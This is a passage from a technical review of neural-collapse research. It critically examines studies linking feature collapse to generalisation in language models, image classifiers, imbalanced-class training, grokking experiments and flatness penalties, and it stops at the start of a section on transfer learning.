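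The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but the models had only 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions, and a simplex in 1,024 dimensions has room for at most 1,025 classes. The classes also vary widely in size. A token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Many contexts are ambiguous too. For example, over half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of them. Identical contexts have identical features, so the comma and the other tokens that can follow share a feature vector, and their classes cannot collapse to separate points. Training error therefore never reaches zero, so training never enters the terminal phase.

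When a simplex does not fit, some classes have to be closer together than others. For any $C$ unit vectors in $d<C$ dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d(C-1)}} .$$

For 29,233 classes this is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024, whereas every cosine in a simplex of that many classes would be about −0.00003. Gao and colleagues proved that in the unconstrained features model, as weight decay approaches zero, the class weights approach the arrangement in which the two closest classes are as far apart as possible. They call this a Grassmannian frame, but they define such a frame as one that minimises the largest absolute cosine, which treats opposite vectors as identical. The two arrangements differ for four classes in a plane, which should form a cross, while a Grassmannian frame of four vectors has lines 45 degrees apart.

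Wu and Papyan used a looser target called hyperspherical uniformity, in which the class means spread evenly over a sphere. They measured it by how much the logarithm of the distance between normalised class means varies from pair to pair.

Wu and Papyan trained models with 30 combinations of width and depth, ranging from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. They trained for one, three or ten epochs, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. Larger and longer-trained models had less within-class variability, more evenly spread class means and closer agreement between the classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule. They also had lower validation loss (cross-entropy on held-out stories). Self-duality (NC3) did not develop consistently with scale, but the alignment between weights and class means became more similar across classes, which Wu and Papyan call uniform duality.

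Some of these trends may come from how collapse was measured. For NC1, Wu and Papyan divided the CDNV by the squared distance between the class means a second time, to give more weight to pairs of classes that are hard to separate. If all features double in length, the ordinary CDNV stays the same, but this version falls to a quarter. They report that the class means grew longer with width and training, so their NC1 would have fallen even if the relative spread had stayed the same. Their measure of equal lengths also depends on scale, because it divides the standard deviation of the log lengths by the mean of the log lengths, and doubling every length raises the mean without changing the standard deviation.

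Width also improves the spread of the class means, even if the model has learned nothing about language, because randomly chosen directions are closer to orthogonal in higher dimensions. Their root-mean-square cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024, almost exactly the lowest possible values.

To hold scale fixed, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model with 768 feature dimensions for one epoch, changing only the random order of the training data. For each collapse measure, the table gives the share of the variation in validation loss that it accounts for ($R^2$) and the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong ($p$).

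| Measure | $R^2$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variability (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Uniform duality | 0.00 | 0.9784 |
| Agreement with nearest class mean (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Wu and Papyan concluded that collapse is "not simply a side-effect of training" and may contribute to generalisation in its own right. The results do show that scale can't explain every correlation. They also show that scale can mislead, since uniform duality correlated with validation loss across the full set of models but not among the 21 copies.

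The evidence linking variability collapse, the core of the phenomenon, to generalisation is weak. With seven tests, a cautious threshold for each is 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and only hyperspherical uniformity, self-duality and NC4 pass it. NC4 has the strongest link, but it is the only measure that Wu and Papyan computed on the validation set, so a model that represents the validation text poorly could have both a high validation loss and low agreement between the two rules. $R^2$ does not show the direction of a relationship or the size of the differences in loss. Those differences may have been small, since identical models trained on the same data in a different order usually end up with very similar losses.

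A more basic problem is that these runs hardly test generalisation, because after a single epoch a model fits its training stories about as well as new ones. A data order that happens to make training more efficient will lower both training and validation loss, and may also bring the geometry closer to collapse. To show that collapse matters for generalisation, one would need to compare models with the same training loss, or relate collapse to the gap between training and validation loss.

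A later study of larger models, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026), casts doubt on the trend with scale. It analysed 14 pretrained GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It split the total variance of the features into three parts: the spread among contexts with the same next token, among tokens in the same category, and among ten categories of tokens. The first part, which would be zero under NC1, made up 79 to 91 per cent of the variance in 13 of the models and 69 per cent in GPT-2 XL. This share tended to fall with size in GPT-2 but rose in Qwen2.5, and it was 83 per cent in the smallest Pythia model and 89 per cent in the largest.

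Abrahao measured features one layer before the last and used Wikipedia text, so his figures are not directly comparable with Wu and Papyan's. But he also found that a version of the CDNV had produced a false trend with scale in an earlier draft of his paper. The trend disappeared when he used the standard CDNV. The earlier version appears to contain the same extra factor as Wu and Papyan's NC1.

He also withdrew an earlier claim that the class means form a simplex, which had relied on their average cosine. If $C$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is always $-1/(C-1)$, whatever their arrangement. Suppose two of four class means are at one point and the other two are at the opposite point. Two of the six cosines are then 1 and four are −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron, although classes that share a mean are impossible to tell apart. Testing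 whether the angles are equal requires measuring how much the cosines vary across pairs of classes.

In language modelling, complete collapse would actually make predictions worse. The features determine the probabilities the model gives to every token. If all contexts followed by "cat" had the same features, the model would give "dog" the same probability after "She went home to feed her" as after "A lion is a very big". Abrahao proved a version of this for a choice between two tokens. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of the first token, $I$ the information that the context provides about the choice, and $R$ an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. The variance of the features is then at least

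$$\frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I .$$

The probabilities can vary with the context only if the difference between the two scores varies, and with weights of limited length, that requires the features to change. Across 286 pairs of tokens in four models, the variance of the score difference always exceeded the corresponding minimum and was typically 21 times as large. The result therefore rules out complete collapse but does not predict how much variance a model will have.

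Predictions can also improve during training while categories become less distinct. In Pythia, predictions improved throughout training, but the share of variance between categories rose to 15–21 per cent within the first thousand steps and then fell to 5–7 per cent by mid-training. It partly recovered in four of the six sizes examined.

### Loss functions

Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison because the feature space has room for a simplex and the labels are mostly unambiguous. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and the squared loss. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With the paper's setting of $\gamma=3$, an example with $p=0.9$ contributes a thousandth of its cross-entropy loss.

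They proved that the minimum is a collapsed simplex for a family of losses that includes the first three. When the total difference between the correct score and the wrong ones is fixed, each of these losses is lowest if all the wrong classes have equal scores. The argument that yields a simplex for cross-entropy therefore also applies to them. Earlier proofs cover the squared loss.

Zhou and colleagues trained WideResNet networks on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Mini-ImageNet, with widths from a quarter to twice the standard, and averaged the results over three random seeds. With the widest networks and 800 epochs of training on CIFAR10, all four losses produced collapse and nearly the same test accuracy. In some smaller or more briefly trained networks, test accuracy differed noticeably between losses. Zhou and colleagues argue that one loss can outperform another only when training falls short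 of the collapsed solution.

Zhou and colleagues' results are equally consistent with collapse determining test accuracy and with collapse having no effect, because all four groups of fully trained networks had collapsed. Greater width and longer training improved accuracy under every loss, and either could have brought the four accuracies together by giving each network enough capacity and time. On CIFAR100, they also tuned the weight decay separately for each loss and network to get the best accuracy, which would tend to narrow any differences.

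Zhu and colleagues trained networks with three optimisers, and all of them collapsed but generalised differently, so collapse is unlikely to determine test accuracy. Accuracy varied with the optimiser but not with the loss, plausibly because changing the optimiser alters the earlier layers more than changing the loss does. The losses also seem to give equal accuracy only when the labels are clean, since Nguyen and colleagues found label smoothing more accurate than cross-entropy when some labels were wrong.

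*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that training error, test error and the collapse measures all converge sooner with label smoothing than with cross-entropy. Because all three change together, the result cannot show whether faster collapse contributed to the faster fall in test error.

### Imposing the simplex

Researchers can also impose part of the geometry. Zhu and colleagues froze the classifier as a simplex and matched the accuracy of a learned one, so the network does not need to learn the classifier's weights. But both versions end up with a simplex, so the result does not show whether collapsed networks generalise better than uncollapsed ones.

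Experiments with other fixed shapes are more informative. Kothapalli describes earlier work in which Pernici and others fixed the classifier's weight vectors to the corners of a simplex, a cube or an orthoplex (the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron). All three performed about as well as a learned classifier on image classification. The smallest cube with room for ten classes has four dimensions, and some of the ten vectors must be only 60 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex. If accuracy is similar with such different angles, the exact angles of the simplex cannot matter much for ordinary test images.

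A fixed simplex has an arbitrary orientation, so the earlier layers have to align the features with it. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, rotate the simplex towards the features instead. At each training step, their method updates a running average of the class means, finds the rotation that brings a simplex closest to them, and uses the rotated simplex as the classifier. A small penalty on changes in the rotation stops the classifier from jumping between equally good solutions. The class weights therefore form an exact simplex throughout training, and only the features have to collapse.

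Markou and colleagues compared this method with a learned classifier and a fixed simplex, using five random seeds for each. The table gives median test accuracy (%) after 50 and 200 epochs, in that order.

| Dataset | Network | Learned | Fixed simplex | Nearest simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 80.47 → 83.97 | 80.63 → 84.53 | 81.76 → 84.78 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG13 | 86.70 → 90.34 | 70.99 → 72.48 | 88.30 → 90.98 |
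| CIFAR100 | ResNet50 | 45.91 → 51.29 | 45.37 → 48.03 | 48.38 → 50.52 |
| CIFAR100 | VGG13 | 60.82 → 67.54 | 60.10 → 62.78 | 62.39 → 67.14 |
| STL10 | ResNet50 | 55.41 → 63.60 | 58.11 → 64.33 | 57.56 → 62.75 |
| STL10 | VGG13 | 66.09 → 81.61 | 66.15 → 79.53 | 68.78 → 79.94 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 52.64 → 60.02 | 58.85 → 61.47 | 63.40 → 65.36 |

After 50 epochs, the nearest simplex beat the learned classifier in all seven cases. By epoch 200 it was ahead in three and behind in four, with a median difference of −0.40 points. It therefore mostly helped networks converge faster, which is also how Markou and colleagues present it.

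ImageNet is an apparent exception, with the nearest simplex still 5.34 points ahead at the end, but the learned classifier had not finished training. Its accuracy on the training images was 77 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the nearest simplex. Markou and colleagues note that a learned classifier trained with the same type of optimiser reportedly reaches 65.5 per cent on the test images by epoch 350, almost the same as their own result. Their method peaked at around epoch 80.

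The VGG13 networks on STL10 are a better test of generalisation, because the median training accuracy was 100 per cent with both the learned classifier and the nearest simplex. Test accuracy was between 81.3 and 81.9 per cent with the learned classifier, and between 79.5 and 80.9 per cent with the nearest simplex. If imposing the simplex improved generalisation, one would expect the opposite result, though one network on one dataset is not enough to show that the simplex is harmful.

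The fixed simplex did worst on CIFAR10 with VGG13, where test accuracy after 200 epochs ranged from 56.9 to 90.5 per cent across the five seeds. Training accuracy ranged from 59.6 to 99.1 per cent, so some of these networks failed to fit even the training images. Their poor test results are therefore weak evidence of how well a collapsed network generalises.

An imposed simplex also does not always save memory. On ImageNet, the fixed simplex reduced memory use only from 27.5 to 27.2 gigabytes. Zhu and colleagues found a saving when they also cut the number of feature dimensions. The full version of the nearest-simplex method, which also passes gradients through the search for the best rotation, needed 18.9 gigabytes for a ResNet50 on CIFAR100, compared with 2.6 for a learned classifier.

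### When some classes are rare

A fixed simplex has a clearer purpose when some classes have far fewer training examples than others. In 2021, Fang and others found that, in their layer-peeled model, severe imbalance can make the weight vectors of the rare classes merge, so the classifier cannot tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse, and it is almost the reverse of neural collapse.

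The penalised model of Zhu and colleagues shows why this happens. Suppose there are $N$ training examples in total, each rare class has $n_B$ of them, and all the rare classes share one weight vector and one feature vector. To separate them, move each class's weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ and its features a small distance $\delta$ in a direction of its own, with directions that sum to zero. The loss on each rare example falls by about $\varepsilon\delta$. The training loss is an average over all $N$ examples, so each rare class contributes a gain of $n_B\varepsilon\delta/N$. The extra penalty per class is

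$$\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\varepsilon^2+\frac{n_B\lambda_H}{2}\delta^2\;\ge\;\varepsilon\delta\sqrt{n_B\lambda_W\lambda_H} .$$

Separation therefore lowers the regularised loss only if $n_B>N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H$. With 10,000 examples in total and $\lambda_W\lambda_H=10^{-6}$, classes with 100 or fewer examples stay merged. Adding examples of the common classes to bring the total to 20,000 raises the threshold to 400, because each rare class then makes up a smaller part of the average loss while the penalty on its weights is unchanged.

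As weight decay approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the rare classes separate, but the class means still do not form a regular simplex. Thrampoulidis and others showed in 2022 that in this limit the scores keep the symmetric pattern of a simplex, but the weights and features that produce them have unequal lengths and angles.

Freezing the classifier as a simplex prevents the weights from merging. Because the simplex is symmetrical, every example's features are then optimised under the same conditions, so they end up equally long and aligned with their class's weight vector, however rare the class is. Yang and others proved in 2022 that collapse occurs in this setting despite the imbalance. Markou and colleagues say the method handles imbalanced data effectively, but that a later version with a learned rotation raised test accuracy only minimally.

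Better accuracy on rare classes would not show that collapse helps on balanced data, where ordinary training already gives every class its own direction. Even on imbalanced data, the benefit might come from removing the effect of class frequency rather than from the simplex. In the calculation above, doubling the weight of each rare example in the loss cuts the number of examples needed for separation to a quarter, without constraining the classifier's angles. A fair test of the simplex would therefore compare it with a learned classifier trained on a reweighted loss.

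## Can a network generalise when collapse is prevented?

Networks that collapse by different amounts usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot show whether collapse matters. A more direct test is to stop a network from collapsing and see whether it still generalises. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this with an image classifier in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* and found no loss of accuracy. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, concluded that the timing of collapse explains the timing of generalisation, which seems to contradict that result. Both papers rely on an unusual kind of training run called grokking.

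### Grokking

In most training runs, a network gets better on new data while it is still learning to fit its training data, so a geometric change during that period could be linked to either. In grokking, the two happen at different times. Power and others described grokking in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime. The network memorises its training sums while it still fails on held-out ones. Then, often tens or hundreds of thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the held-out sums rises quickly to a high level.

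Because of the delay, we can rule out any property that is complete by the time of memorisation and doesn't change afterwards as what turns a memorising network into one that generalises. A property that changes only when generalisation starts could be a cause of generalisation or a consequence of it, or the two could have a common cause. Weight decay is an obvious candidate for a common cause, because it keeps acting on the weights after training error has reached zero.

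### Delayed collapse as an explanation

Sakamoto and Sato start from a bound on test error. Let $V_c$ be the population variance of class $c$, and let $a_{ck}$ be the distance from the population mean of class $c$ to the boundary where the classifier gives classes $c$ and $k$ equal scores. If the mean lies on the wrong side of that boundary, $a_{ck}$ is zero. With $\pi_c$ as the share of class $c$ in the data,

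$$P(\text{error})\;\le\;\sum_{c}\pi_c\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{V_c}{V_c+a_{ck}^2}.$$

The proof bounds the chance of confusing class $c$ with each other class and adds these bounds together. The resulting bound therefore covers the trained classifier's decisions, whereas the basic variance inequality covers only the nearest-class-mean rule. However, the bound gets looser as the number of classes grows. If the variance is 0.01 of the squared distance between means and every boundary lies halfway between them, the limit on the error is 3.8 per cent with two classes and 35 per cent with ten.

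Training acts on the variance of the training examples, so a second theorem bounds the gap between that variance and $V_c$. Both variances are computed after dividing all features by the length of the longest feature vector, so neither can exceed 1. The bound shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples per class and grows with the product of the layers' weight norms. It is far too large to be informative in the paper's own experiments. With the constants from the proof and about 100 images per class, as in the main experiment, the bound is more than 200, and bringing it below 1 would take tens of millions of images per class. The link between the two variances therefore has to be measured for these networks.

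The third theorem shows that, for a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the training loss falls below $\epsilon_1$ after about $\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac1{\epsilon_1}$ steps, and the rescaled variance of the training features falls to the order of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ after about $\tfrac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\tfrac1{\epsilon_2}$ steps. Only the second step count depends on $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is small, the network can fit its training data long before the theorem guarantees collapse.

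Weight decay promotes collapse by gradually balancing the last two layers. Let $W_L$ be the classifier and $W_{L-1}$ the layer that produces the features, with no nonlinearity between them. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss changes $W_L^\top W_L$ and $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ by the same amount. The difference between them, $D$, therefore changes only through weight decay, following $D'(t)=-2\lambda D(t)$. Shrinking $D$ a hundredfold takes about 230 units of time at $\lambda=0.01$ and 2,300 at $\lambda=0.001$. Once $D$ is zero, the features lie only in directions the classifier uses. Two training examples with the same scores must then have the same features, so a network that has fitted its labels has also collapsed.

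The theorem on timing builds on a 2025 proof by Jacot and others and shares its assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, and from the second layer onwards no layer may be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that never approaches zero, which excludes ReLU. The starting weights must satisfy a further condition, and training must use gradient descent on the squared loss. Sakamoto and Sato's main experiment departs from several of these assumptions by using ReLU, the AdamW optimiser and hidden layers of 200 units for 1,000 training images.

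The theorems also do not prove that generalisation must come late. They guarantee collapse by a certain time but do not rule out earlier collapse, and a large variance weakens the bound on test error without making the error itself large. The evidence for a delay therefore comes from the experiments.

In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 300,000 steps. They multiplied the starting weights by eight, a known way to produce grokking on images. Soon after the network fitted its training set, the training images of two digits were on the correct sides of the boundary between them, but the unseen images were widely spread and many fell on the wrong side. After 100,000 steps, the training images had clustered tightly, the spread of the unseen images had narrowed, and test accuracy had reached 88 per cent.

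When the training was repeated with several strengths of weight decay and five random seeds, the rescaled variance of the training features fell in each setting at about the time test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted its training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. The class means also approached equal lengths and right angles to each other, an arrangement that becomes a simplex once the global mean is subtracted. Fashion-MNIST gave the same pattern.

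This is good evidence that collapse and delayed generalisation occur together in these networks, but weaker evidence that collapse is the cause. Sakamoto and Sato shifted the timing by changing weight decay, which also affects the size of the weights in every layer, and smaller weights might improve test accuracy directly. The narrowing of the unseen clusters doesn't establish the cause either, since fewer test errors would also produce it.

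The other networks in the paper did not grok. A convolutional network on MNIST fitted its training images, tightened its clusters and improved on test images at the same time. Sakamoto and Sato suggest that convolutions extract useful features from the start, so the network doesn't go through a stage with loose clusters. With a weight decay of 0.1, the clusters kept tightening after training accuracy reached 100 per cent, and test accuracy rose a little further. Small transformers on two of three text datasets also improved gradually while the variance fell.

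In a one-layer vision transformer on MNIST, however, the rescaled variance and test accuracy followed different trends, while the ordinary ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell as accuracy rose. Sakamoto and Sato explain that low variance helps little until the class means have separated, and their bound does contain the distance $a_{ck}$ as well as the variance. But this also means that the rescaled variance, which they present as the key measure, can be a poor guide to test accuracy.

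### Clustering before generalisation

Ting Han and her co-authors used the original arithmetic setting, training a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps with AdamW and a weight decay of 1.0. They used half of the examples for validation and averaged the results over three seeds. To measure collapse, they summed the CDNV over all pairs of classes. This sum was already falling during memorisation, well before validation accuracy rose, and it fell sharply again when generalisation began.

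They compared it with relative flatness, which Petzka and others introduced in 2021. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely alter the training loss. Ordinary measures of curvature have a defect: halving the last-layer weights and doubling the features changes no prediction but makes the loss four times as curved. Relative flatness corrects for this by weighting the curvature by the weights:

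$$\kappa=\sum_{j,k}\langle w_j,w_k\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{jk}),$$

where $H_{jk}$ holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weight vectors of classes $j$ and $k$. A low $\kappa$ means a flat solution. For cross-entropy, $\kappa$ is at most

$$\lVert W\rVert_F^2\cdot\operatorname{Ave}_i\big(1-\lVert p_i\rVert^2\big)\lVert h_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of class probabilities that the network predicts for training example $i$. Ting Han and colleagues used this simpler expression in their experiments. The factor $1-\lVert p_i\rVert^2$ measures uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all the classes are equally likely and about 0.02 if the network gives one class a probability of 99 per cent.

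In the arithmetic runs, $\kappa$ stayed high throughout memorisation and dropped only when validation accuracy began to rise. Ting Han and colleagues concluded that flatness is the better indicator of generalisation, though they acknowledge that a coincidence in time does not establish a cause. A third quantity, representativeness, which describes how well the training features cover the features of new data, also improved when validation accuracy began to rise. In Petzka and others' theory, flatness can predict generalisation only when representativeness is good. Timing alone therefore cannot single out flatness. It also cannot separate flatness from weight size, because $\kappa$ depends on the size of the classifier's weights and weight decay was strong.

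Sakamoto and Sato consider these results consistent with their own. The CDNV also falls when the class means move apart, which happens as the network fits its training set. If the distance between them triples while the spread stays the same, the CDNV falls to a ninth. The early fall could therefore come from the means moving apart, and the clusters might still tighten later, as the network generalises.

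This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require measuring both quantities in the same grokking run, and Ting Han and colleagues reported only the ratio. Sakamoto and Sato excluded modular arithmetic from their study because they regard it as closer to regression than to classification. Their error bound also doesn't justify preferring the variance alone, because $V_c/a_{ck}^2$ is itself a ratio of variance to squared distance.

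The two papers can be reconciled more simply, because Ting Han and colleagues measured clustering on training examples, while the error bound depends on the population. Training collapse need not carry over to unseen examples, so under either paper's account it can begin early even if the network generalises late. Because it begins early, training collapse is a poor signal that generalisation has begun.

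### Does collapse imply flatness?

Ting Han and colleagues explain why collapse and flatness so often appear together with a proposition about fully collapsed networks. Let the $k$ centred class means form a simplex with vectors of length $M$, let no uncentred mean be longer than $M$, and let the classifier's weight vectors be $\lambda$ times the centred means. (Here, $\lambda$ is the scale of the classifier and not weight decay.)

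In such a network, the correct class outscores every other class by $\lambda M^2\tfrac{k}{k-1}$. Each wrong class therefore gets a probability of at most $e^{-\lambda M^2k/(k-1)}$, and the uncertainty in the formula for $\kappa$ shrinks at the same exponential rate. The squared weight norm, $\lambda^2kM^2$, grows much more slowly. Multiplying the factors together gives

$$\kappa\;\le\;\lambda^2k^3M^4\,\frac{e^{-\lambda M^2k/(k-1)}}{\big(1+(k-1)e^{-\lambda M^2k/(k-1)}\big)^2}.$$

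With ten classes and $M=1$, the bound is about 184 at $\lambda=3$, 1.5 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.00009 at $\lambda=20$. The class means and their clusters are identical in all three cases, so collapse does not determine flatness. According to the paper's appendix, the loss can remain sharp even when collapse is perfect. A perfectly collapsed network becomes flat only as $\lambda$ grows, and cross-entropy encourages this growth.

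The same thing happens without collapse. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying its last-layer weights and biases by a growing factor makes the uncertainty fall exponentially while the squared weight norm grows only quadratically, so $\kappa$ goes to zero. The predicted classes don't change. The proposition is therefore mostly about confidence. A network that fits its training labels with large enough margins is flat, whether or not its features form a simplex.

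A network that has collapsed on random labels also meets the proposition's conditions, so it can be arbitrarily flat and still do no better than chance on new data. Ting Han and colleagues accept that neither collapse nor flatness is sufficient for generalisation. The training features must also represent the data source, and the features of a network that has memorised random labels do not.

### Rewarding loose clusters

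To suppress collapse, Ting Han and colleagues subtracted 0.001 times the clustering measure from the cross-entropy loss. Training then favours a larger spread within classes and a smaller distance between class means. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 for 250 epochs with this loss and with plain cross-entropy, using three random seeds.

Under the modified loss, the clustering measure fell briefly and then rose throughout training, and the angles between the class means moved well away from those of a simplex. The change in loss affected neither training accuracy nor validation accuracy, which was around 78 per cent, and $\kappa$ stayed low. Taken at face value, the experiment shows that a network can generalise just as well without collapse.

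A possible objection is that the extra variance lies in directions the classifier ignores. A ResNet18 has 512 feature dimensions, but only nine of them can affect which of ten classes has the highest score. The modified loss rewards spread in any direction. In those nine, the cross-entropy penalises spread because it makes predictions less certain. In the other 503, only weight decay would limit it, as it does in Wu and Mondelli's proof, and these runs used no weight decay.

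For example, suppose two class means lie 10 apart and each class has almost no variance. Adding a variance of 100 to each class in the directions the classifier ignores raises the CDNV from about 0 to 1. Every prediction stays the same, and so does Papyan and colleagues' trace ratio, provided the class means do not move. In Sakamoto and Sato's proof, only the variance along differences between the classifier's weight vectors contributes to the error. The features might therefore have remained just as tightly clustered in the directions that determine the predictions.

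The changed angles do not rule this out, because class means can also shift in directions that the classifier ignores. Measuring the variance along the directions the classifier uses would settle the question, but the paper does not report it. Without that measurement, the experiment shows only that a network can reach the same accuracy without tight clusters in the full feature space.

Indirect evidence comes from Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, who reused the suppression method. Their measure, the magnitude potential, describes how well a set of points $X$ represents a point $z$:

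$$\rho(z,X)=\sum_{x\in X}e^{-t\,\lVert x-z\rVert}\,w(x),$$

with the weights $w(x)$ chosen so that $\rho$ equals 1 at every point of $X$, and with $t$ setting the scale. Dividing the potential of an example's own class by that of the whole dataset gives a ratio that is high when the example sits well inside its class. To compute it for a training example, they first leave that example out of the set.

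Torkamani and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with plain cross-entropy and another with the loss that suppresses collapse. The ratio followed nearly the same course in both networks. They concluded that the ratio tracks generalisation whether or not a network collapses.

The comparison is uneven because the ordinary network trained for 400 epochs on the official data split, while the other trained for 250 epochs with the training set split into 40,000 and 10,000 images. The paper's discussion of the experiment gives no accuracy or collapse measurements for either network, so it does not show how far collapse was suppressed. It also describes the added term as pushing class means apart, but rewarding a larger CDNV pulls them together.

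More importantly, Torkamani and colleagues computed the ratio from the ten class scores, not from the features. Spread in directions that the classifier ignores doesn't affect the scores. If suppression had loosened the clusters only in those directions, we would therefore expect the two networks to have nearly identical ratios, as they did. The result doesn't prove that this happened, since the ratio may respond only weakly to changes in spread, but it gives the objection some support.

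The baseline's low accuracy also limits the result. Ting Han and colleagues used a ResNet18 designed for larger images, without data augmentation or weight decay. When they adapted the first layers to CIFAR10's small images and added random crops and flips, validation accuracy rose from 78 to 94 per cent. In this more accurate network, the same reward for loose clusters no longer raised the clustering measure, and a reward ten times as strong made training unstable. They ran these tests with a single seed. Their evidence for good accuracy without collapse therefore comes from a network that makes nearly four times as many errors as an ordinary one. Their method did not prevent collapse at 94 per cent, so it remains open whether a network can reach that accuracy without collapsing.

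### Penalising flat solutions

For the opposite test, Ting Han and colleagues rewarded sharp solutions by subtracting a multiple of $\kappa$ from the loss. Without constraints, this makes the weights and features grow without limit, so the researchers scaled every feature vector to length 1 and capped the norm of the classifier's weights. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR10 (a ResNet10 according to the main text, a ResNet18 according to the appendix) and a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. They also fine-tuned two language models, TinyBERT and DistilGPT2, to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment.

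Training accuracy still approached 100 per cent in all four cases, but validation accuracy fell. The table compares validation accuracy (%) with and without the penalty. It also gives $\kappa$ under the penalty and the highest value that the cap allows, which is the cap squared, multiplied by $1-1/C$.

| Network and data | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | $\kappa$ with penalty | Highest possible $\kappa$ |
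|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | 78 | 60 | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42–43 | 38 | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44 | 38 | above 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45 | 37 | above 600 | 720 |

Ting Han and colleagues then removed the penalty after 200 of 400 training epochs on CIFAR10. Validation accuracy climbed back to about 78 per cent, and $\kappa$ dropped to 1.91. The other networks recovered in the same way. The researchers describe this as delayed generalisation similar to grokking, and take it as strong evidence that flatness is necessary.

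The last two columns of the table suggest a less interesting explanation. When the lengths of the features and weights are limited, $\kappa$ can approach its maximum only if the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes. On CIFAR10, a value of 2,210 implies that the correct class received an average probability of at most about 22 per cent on the training images. (The penalty used softened probabilities. If the reported value did too, the real figure could be about 42 per cent.) An ordinary network would give the correct class close to 100 per cent by that stage of training.

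The penalty was also much larger than the loss it modified. On CIFAR10 it contributed about 22 units, whereas the cross-entropy of a network that treats all ten classes as equally likely is 2.3. Training therefore strongly favoured uncertain predictions and only weakly favoured separating the classes beyond ranking the correct one first. Poor validation accuracy under those conditions may result from blocking confident fitting rather than from sharp minima, and a network this uncertain is not near a minimum of the cross-entropy. Ting Han and colleagues themselves point out that the penalty works only while predictions are uncertain, which puts it in direct conflict with the cross-entropy.

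The recovery is hard to interpret too. When they removed the penalty on CIFAR10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, then gradually lowered it, added weight decay and stopped scaling the features. They had checked that the cap and the scaling do not affect ordinary training. But the new learning rate and weight decay could have improved accuracy by themselves, so the recovery cannot be attributed to flatness alone.

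Results with milder penalties count against the claim that flatness is necessary. When Ting Han and colleagues used a tenth of the original penalty on CIFAR10, $\kappa$ stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78 per cent. They acknowledge that this setting can produce sharp solutions "without significantly degrading performance". With the original penalty and a weight cap of 20 instead of 50, accuracy was about 75 per cent.

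The two interventions had more similar effects than the paper's title suggests. A mild reward for loose clusters left accuracy unchanged, and one ten times as strong kept validation accuracy below 60 per cent before training broke down. A mild penalty on flatness lowered accuracy slightly, and one ten times as strong lowered it to 60 per cent. If the mild reward shows that collapse is unnecessary for generalisation, the mild penalty is similar evidence that flatness is unnecessary.

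The same conclusion follows from appending a large constant vector to every feature vector and giving it zero weight in the classifier. This changes no prediction but lengthens the features, and $\kappa$ grows in proportion to their squared length. Any network that generalises well can therefore be modified to have an arbitrarily high $\kappa$. In the paper's abstract, flatness is only "potentially necessary", which is a weaker claim than the title's.

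Ting Han and colleagues also note that training networks towards flatter solutions does not substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that ordinary stochastic gradient descent already finds flat enough solutions, and that relative flatness may be more useful as a diagnostic than as a training target.

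## Do collapsed features help on new classes and unfamiliar inputs?

Developers often train a network on one task and reuse its features for another, which is called transfer learning. They keep the layers below the classifier and fit a new classifier to the new classes. When they have only about one to twenty labelled examples per class, this is called few-shot learning. Transfer learning works well only if images of the new classes also form separate clusters in feature space. Training does not directly encourage this, because the loss depends only on the old classes.

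### When collapse extends to new classes

Galanti and colleagues argue that such clusters do form if a network has trained on enough classes. They reason first from training images to new images of the same classes, then to new classes. For the first step, they bound the population CDNV of two source classes (the classes used in training) by its value on the training images plus terms that typically shrink like $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples per class.

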